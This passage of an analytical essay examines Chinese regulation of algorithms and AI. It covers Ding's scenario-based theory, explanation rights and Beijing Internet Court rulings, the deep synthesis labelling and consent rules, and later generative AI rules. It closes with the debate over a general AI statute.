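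These objections apply better to some kinds of bias than to others. Xiong also cites a 2018 study by Joy Buolamwini of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, who found that commercial face-recognition programs got the sex of black women wrong up to 35% of the time and did much better with white faces. The programs worked badly for one group, and a rule requiring companies to measure errors for each group could have caught the problem. Ding leaves room for specific rules of this kind, so a ban on using certain labels in job advertising would suit the theory better than either the draft's general ban or the final text, which removed that ban and put nothing specific in its place.

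The Personal Information Protection Law goes further by covering outcomes. China Justice Observer interprets its rule on automated decisions to mean that platforms are responsible for whether the results are fair and cannot argue in their defence that technology is neutral. This fits Ding's premise that algorithms are not value-neutral.

### Explanations and the Beijing Internet Court

Someone who has already lost money or an account needs to know why and have a way to challenge the decision. Article 22 requires providers to set up convenient complaint channels, with clear procedures and time limits for a response. If the decision has a major effect, the user can also invoke the duty to explain in Article 17 or the right to an explanation in Article 24.

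Ding wrote about that right in a 2022 *China Legal Science* article, *基于信任的自动化决策* ("Automated decision-making based on trust"). An cites Ding for the view that the right should be procedural. On that view, a person could presumably insist on a proper answer but would have no fixed right to see the model.

Liu Binhua and Zhao Chenchen (2024), who work at a Shanghai court, argue in *算法解释规则的司法续造与审查* that the statutory clause is vague and that judges lack a consistent way of applying it. They propose that judges first ask whether the effect was really major, then decide how much explanation is due based on the setting. Yang Jianxun (2026) also varies the right to an explanation by setting. *算法解释权场景化配置的公私法区分与合作* distinguishes public uses of algorithms, private uses, and mixed ones such as platforms. On a platform, the right would belong to people who have a specific legal relationship with the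 company and whom the decision greatly affects. Both proposals resemble scenario-based regulation, and Yang's begins to define the boundaries between scenarios that are missing from Ding's abstract.

European law tries to keep a human involved in fully automated decisions. In *完全自动化决策拒绝权之正当性及其实现路径*, a study of the right to refuse such decisions, Wang Yuan (2022) would treat this as a duty of the company rather than a right of the individual. This partly avoids Ding's first objection, because the duty applies even if nobody complains.

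At a press conference in November 2026, the vice-president of the Beijing Internet Court, Zhao Changxin, discussed platforms that use algorithms to detect and punish breaches of their rules. Sun Mantao (2026) covered the event for the news site Guangming Online in *平台用算法对用户给予处罚有误判风险*. Limited samples, skewed data and flawed models can all lead to mistakes. Zhao said the court may revoke a penalty if the platform neither submits the basis for it nor reasonably explains how its algorithm identifies breaches and grades their severity, which gives platforms a stronger incentive to explain.

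Zhao gave the example of a trading company that sued an e-commerce platform. The platform had used its own model to score and rank the quality of the company's goods, then deducted a penalty based on the result, but the company did not know the basis for the penalty. The company does not have to understand the model, because the platform risks losing the case if it cannot explain it. This partly addresses Ding's worry about individuals who cannot use their rights. It also fits Ding's view that duties should depend on the setting, since here a private company is imposing a fine.

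The court does not always side with merchants. In another case, a shopkeeper named Zhang sued to recover a penalty for improperly obtaining information. The court dismissed the claim after finding that Zhang had leaked the details of 347 customers to an outside program to get round the platform's system for hiding phone numbers.

Zhao's statement concerns merchants who knew about a penalty and had lost enough to make suing worthwhile. A traveller who paid 60 yuan too much for a hotel room has far less reason to go to court, and may never find out about the overcharge.

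## Deep synthesis and China's technology-by-technology rulemaking

The deep synthesis provisions rely less on users' choices than the rules on recommendation algorithms do. A traveller who suspects a travel site of overcharging can at least change a setting, but a forged video can hurt someone who has never opened the app that made it. The provisions therefore divide duties among everyone who helps to make or spread the content, including providers, technical supporters and users.

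### One face swap, step by step

Suppose a start-up builds a face-swapping model, a photo app offers it to the public, and an office worker uses the app to put a colleague's face into a film clip. The start-up is the technical supporter, the app's owner is the provider and the office worker is the user.

Article 9 requires the app to verify the office worker's real identity, for example through a phone or identity card number, before the worker can post anything. Article 14 requires the app and the start-up to prompt the office worker to tell the colleague and get separate consent, meaning consent to this use alone. The prompt may make a careless user reconsider, but a malicious user can ignore it because neither company has to check that the colleague agreed.

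Because the tool edits faces, Article 15 also requires the companies to carry out a security assessment or have a specialist body do it. The same requirement applies to tools that generate objects or scenes involving national security or the national image. Article 10 requires the app to screen both what the office worker uploads and what the model produces.

China's deep synthesis rules require two kinds of marks. Article 16 requires one on all generated or edited content, in a form that does not interfere with use, such as a hidden watermark. Article 17 requires a conspicuous label on content that could mislead the public, including face swaps, cloned voices, lifelike virtual scenes, and chat or writing that imitates a person. Nobody may remove, alter or hide either mark.

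If the clip spreads false information, the app's provider must issue a correction, keep records and report to the CAC. It may also have to suspend or close the office worker's account. App stores must check that the app has completed its assessment and filing, and can refuse to list it if it has not.

Filing uses the procedure and the public-opinion test from the recommendation provisions. Article 19 requires technical supporters to file "by reference" to the rule for providers. The start-up never deals with the public, so it has no power of its own over public opinion. The article leaves unclear whether the start-up must file when the app it supplies does not meet the test.

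### What the drafters kept and added

The recommendation provisions already covered generative algorithms, and the drafters of the deep synthesis rules kept several duties from the earlier text with little change, including internal reviews, a database of illegal material and complaint channels.

| | Recommendation provisions | Deep synthesis provisions |
|---|---|---|
| Who has duties | Mainly service providers | Providers, technical supporters, users and app stores |
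| Identity | A user registration system | Checks on users' real identity |
| Synthetic content | Platforms label unmarked content before spreading it further | Providers mark all content when they generate it, and label it visibly if it could mislead |
| Fake news | News services may not generate it | Neither providers nor users may make or spread it |
| Faces and voices | No specific rule | A prompt to notify the person and get consent, and a security assessment |
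| Groups with their own article | Minors, older people, workers, consumers | None |
| Fine set by the text itself | 10,000 to 100,000 yuan | None |

The change in labelling is the most useful. The older duty, as Toner and colleagues translate it, begins only when a platform discovers the synthetic content, and good forgeries are hard to detect, but the company whose tool made the clip knows it is synthetic.

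By Ding's three variables, the deep synthesis rules improve on the earlier recommendation algorithm rules by distinguishing between the subjects who make, supply and use a tool, although they treat a public body and a private company alike. But they vary less by object, because they drop the separate articles for particular groups. The provider of a face-swapping app for children has the same duties as the provider of one for film studios, unless another law applies.

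Enforcement also depends on other laws. Under Article 22, officials impose penalties set by existing statutes and administrative regulations, with heavier ones for violations that have serious consequences. Article 21 is stronger because it lets officials make a service suspend updates or new registrations when they find a considerable security risk.

### From a viral video to a legal term

In *Tracing the Roots of China's AI Regulations* (2024), Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace reconstructs the history of both rules. He writes that the party's first concern was control over online content. The news app Toutiao chose stories based on what each reader liked, and its founder, Zhang Yiming, said in a December 2016 interview that the app needed no editor-in-chief. State media attacked the app, and in April 2018 the CAC blocked downloads of it for three weeks.

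Deepfakes caught regulators' attention in February 2019, when someone replaced one actress's face with another's in a clip from a 1994 television drama. The video went viral, and its maker withdrew it within two days. By April, a legislative subcommittee had proposed amending the civil code to cover forged likenesses. The face-swapping app Zao became popular that August, and in November the CAC and two other agencies issued rules on online audio and video that required labels for deepfakes. Sheehan finds that the rules were issued quickly but were vague. China had thus addressed deepfakes twice before the 2022 provisions.

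The term "deep synthesis" came from Tencent, the company that owns the messaging app WeChat. In May 2020, Tencent's policy research arm published a report arguing that "deepfake" unfairly stigmatised a useful technology and proposing "deep synthesis" as a neutral name. No state media outlet had used the term before then. It appeared in the title of the CAC's draft in January 2022, though Sheehan could not establish how it got there.

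Sheehan suggests that the report may have partly backfired on Tencent. It described many uses besides face swaps to show the technology's value, and the CAC adopted a similarly broad definition. Restoring a photograph and forging a speech may fall under the same definition partly because Tencent wanted a more attractive name for its industry. From Ding's point of view, this is a poor way to decide what one rule should cover.

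The definition's breadth soon mattered, because OpenAI released ChatGPT five days after the date on the deep synthesis order. The definition already covered generated text, but the drafters had not expected anything so capable or so popular.

### Three later rules

Regulators issued the next rule, the Interim Measures for the Administration of Generative AI Services, eight months later, in July 2023. The measures reused the duties in both earlier texts, including filing, and applied them to services that can write, draw and program in almost any setting. Zhang Linghan, who directs an institute for AI law at China University of Political Science and Law, explains in *Progressive AI regulation* (2026) that the measures focus on services, especially the security of their content, and leave developers more freedom with the underlying models.

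The largest change was in how regulators handled filings. Sheehan reports that the 2023 measures did not alter the filing procedure, but regulators began to withhold acceptance until they thought a model was safe enough. In October 2023, a standards body drafted the tests a model would have to pass. Objectionable material had to make up less than 4% of each training dataset, and more than 90% of the answers to sensitive questions had to be acceptable. Article 25 of the recommendation provisions lets officials refuse a filing only when papers are missing, but they turned the existing procedure into something close to a licence without rewriting the article.

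The second rule deals only with labels. The Cyberspace Administration of China issued the *Methods for Identifying Synthetic Content Generated by Artificial Intelligence* (2025) with the two ministries and the broadcasting regulator, and the rule has been in force since September 2025. It cites both earlier provisions as part of its legal basis. It keeps the combination of hidden and visible marks, and national standards now supply the technical detail. It also connects the two older duties by requiring platforms that spread content to check a file's metadata for the hidden mark that the generating tool should have left.

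The third rule, the 2026 interim measures on anthropomorphic AI services, covers chatbots that behave like people. Nik Roeingh, in an October 2026 post for the European Chinese Law Research Hub, describes AI companions as built for personalised and emotionally intense conversation. Zhang lists the dangers as emotional dependence, isolation and manipulation. The measures require services to make clear that they are AI, which extends the older labelling duty for chat, and they bring back special protection for vulnerable groups. They also regulate a kind of relationship, which is new. A companion can leave a lonely teenager worse off even if it is honestly labelled and says nothing illegal.

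### A technology is not a scenario

Zhang calls the Chinese approach "application-oriented", meaning it focuses on how people use a technology. The term describes the companion rule well, but the deep synthesis provisions much less well.

Voice cloning can serve very different purposes. A patient who has lost the power of speech might use a clone of their old voice to talk to friends. A daughter might recreate her dead father's voice, and a fraudster might imitate a customer to get past a bank's telephone security. Article 14's consent requirement applies to all three because they use the same technique. The patient can easily consent, while the fraudster will not ask for the customer's consent. The father cannot consent, and the article has no rule on who could do so for him.

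Under scenario-based regulation, lawmakers would consider the bank as well as the voice-cloning tool. They could forbid banks to accept a voice alone as proof of identity, which would protect customers even from a cloning program made abroad. The deep synthesis provisions cannot do this, because the bank in this case neither supplies nor uses the tool. A rule for one technology covers the companies that handle it, but the party best placed to prevent the harm may not be one of them.

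The rules do contain one good example of regulation by setting. Article 20 of the recommendation provisions requires services that dispatch workers to protect their pay and rest. Advisers who helped with the drafting told Sheehan that the rule resulted from public anger over a September 2020 article in the magazine *Renwu* about couriers who ran red lights to meet deadlines set by an algorithm. In July 2022, an engineering manager at a delivery platform said that changing the algorithm had become a top priority. Meituan states in its public filing that it calculates four delivery times and gives the courier the longest.

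This is better evidence for Ding's approach than any of the general duties provides, though the rule's effects are hard to separate from those of the scandal and of other official guidance on couriers in 2021. Sheehan adds that, based on anecdotal evidence, couriers' work still seems gruelling and insecure.

Labelling is a strong counterexample. A platform that receives a video often cannot tell whether it came from a film studio, a school or a fraudster. A hidden mark helps only if nearly every tool adds one in a form that every platform can read, so the duty to add one has to be much the same everywhere. Lawmakers can still vary the visible label, since a fake statement by a bank's chief executive plainly needs one and a cartoon dragon hardly does. Article 17's test of whether the public could be misled allows for that difference.

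### Ding on AI legislation

Ding does not seem to have commented on the deep synthesis provisions. The closest statement is in *Deconstruction and Reconstruction of Copyright* (Ding 2024), which proposes giving AI companies the initial right to put their names on works their systems produce, and requiring them to do so under public law when a work carries a high public risk. Unlike a label, which shows how a work was made, a signature would show who is answerable for it. Still, the risk threshold suggests that Ding would find Article 17 easier to defend than Article 16's duty to mark everything.

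Ding's views on AI legislation in general are clearer. In *人工智能风险的法律规制* (2024), Ding examines the European Union's AI Act, which tries to cover all uses of AI. The Act separates risks to product safety from risks to fundamental rights and sorts AI into four levels: prohibited, high, limited and minimal risk. It adds special rules for generative AI and large models. Ding accepts that the classification makes some sense but finds the levels unscientific and rigid, and blames this on the attempt to regulate all AI risk uniformly.

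Ding argues that China should not simply copy this. He thinks lawmakers should regulate AI by industry, sector and existing legal relationship, with rules aimed at those who apply AI or at products that contain it. For instance, a hospital that uses software to read scans already owes duties to its patients, and a rule could build on those. For the companies that develop AI systems, Ding wants binding rules on national security and major public safety, and self-regulation for the rest. Public authorities would have separate rules, and tort law would deal with harm caused by businesses after it happens.

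Ding therefore comes closest to favoring separate rules for each sector. The article's abstract does not reject a general AI law or say whether one should be passed before or after the sector rules. The argument would fit a law that left most duties to particular sectors, but not one that ranked every system on a single scale of risk.

Ding's argument also does not endorse China's existing method of regulating AI by technique. Article 14 of the deep synthesis rules requires technical supporters to manage their training data regardless of how their customers use the model, and Article 19 requires them to file with regulators. Ding would probably leave much of this to self-regulation. The security assessment for tools that generate scenes involving national security fits the theory better, since Ding wants binding rules on national security.

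The reliance on tort law is harder to reconcile with Ding's later view that such law works poorly for tiny harms to very large numbers of people. A lawsuit could work for the colleague in the film clip, who has a serious complaint against one person whom the identity check helps to find. But if a seller generates thousands of fake reviews and a million shoppers each lose two yuan, nobody has a reason to sue, even though the total loss is two million yuan. Ding's proposal to protect groups would have to cover such cases.

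### Small rules or a single statute

Hong Kong's Legislative Council Secretariat, in *Regulation of artificial intelligence in the European Union and the Mainland* (2025), contrasts the European law with the mainland's "targeted and progressive approach". Zhang Linghan defends that approach, arguing that each rule addresses a danger people can already observe and improves on the one before, so regulators do not have to predict what AI will become. Sheehan partly supports this view, observing that the stream of rules is often a deliberate way of finding out which measures work, though it can look haphazard.

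Angela Zhang (no relation is implied by the shared surname) is less confident.

Angela Zhang (2024), a law professor then at the University of Hong Kong, argues that China regulates its AI companies leniently to speed up technical progress. She writes that this may give them a short-term advantage over American and European rivals, but that the rules could fall behind the technology and allow accidents or even disasters.

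The two scholars disagree most over dangers that give no early warning. Zao became popular in August 2019, and new rules followed quickly, in November. But this method depends on a visible and fairly mild scandal that shows regulators what to fix. If the first sign of trouble is a catastrophe, even a quick response comes too late. Ding's proposal partly addresses this problem, because it would keep binding rules on national security and major public safety for developers in every sector.

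Some Chinese scholars want to keep the technology-specific rules and improve them. Deng Jianpeng and Ma Wenjie (2024), who call the method "case-by-case" lawmaking, want regulators to give up the goal of zero risk, rely more on industry standards and corporate commitments, and formally evaluate each rule so they can adjust it. Zhou Hanhua (2024), of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, also prefers small steps, because a one-size-fits-all law could do damage that is hard to reverse.

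One argument for a statute is that departmental rules carry limited penalties. The deep synthesis provisions set no fine of their own, and the law firm Haldanes (2024) notes that breaking such lower-ranking rules does not directly lead to criminal liability. Haldanes describes China's approach as "regulation first, legislation second", with the early rules providing experience for a later law. Another argument is that a statute could improve coordination among regulators. In DigiChina's *Analyzing an Expert Proposal for China’s Artificial Intelligence Law*, Mingli Shi explains that one expert draft would create a national AI office to stop several agencies from claiming authority over the same subject.

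A second draft, *Artificial Intelligence Law of the People's Republic of China*, came from a group of scholars that included Zhang Linghan. It sets out when developers, providers and users are liable for misuse, and in most cases allows companies to train models on copyrighted material. The Global Times, a state-run newspaper, lists "special application scenarios" among the draft's main parts, alongside rights, security duties and supervision. A single statute can thus leave room for rules for specific settings, which narrows the difference between a general law and Ding's approach.

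Zhang's part in the draft also shows that a scholar can defend small rules and still support a statute. In a 2024 article on what kind of AI law China needs, Zhang argued for a law of general provisions that lawmakers would then develop step by step, and the 2026 essay presents the existing rules as a transition to a fuller law. Zhang and Ding differ more over the specific rules under those general provisions. Zhang is content to add a rule whenever a new technology causes trouble, while Ding would organise the rules by the fields where people use the technology.

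China's legislature, the National People's Congress, included AI legislation in its work plans for 2025 and 2026 but has published no official draft, according to Legal 500's *Topics and Regulatory Trends in China's AI Governance*. On 3 November 2026, China's economic planning agency said the country would speed up AI legislation and set safety standards for the whole life cycle of AI systems, as ifeng reported in "China fits AI with a 'safety valve'". Such standards would apply while a company is still developing a model, before anyone knows which hospital, bank or photo app will use it, and Ding would leave most of that stage to self-regulation.
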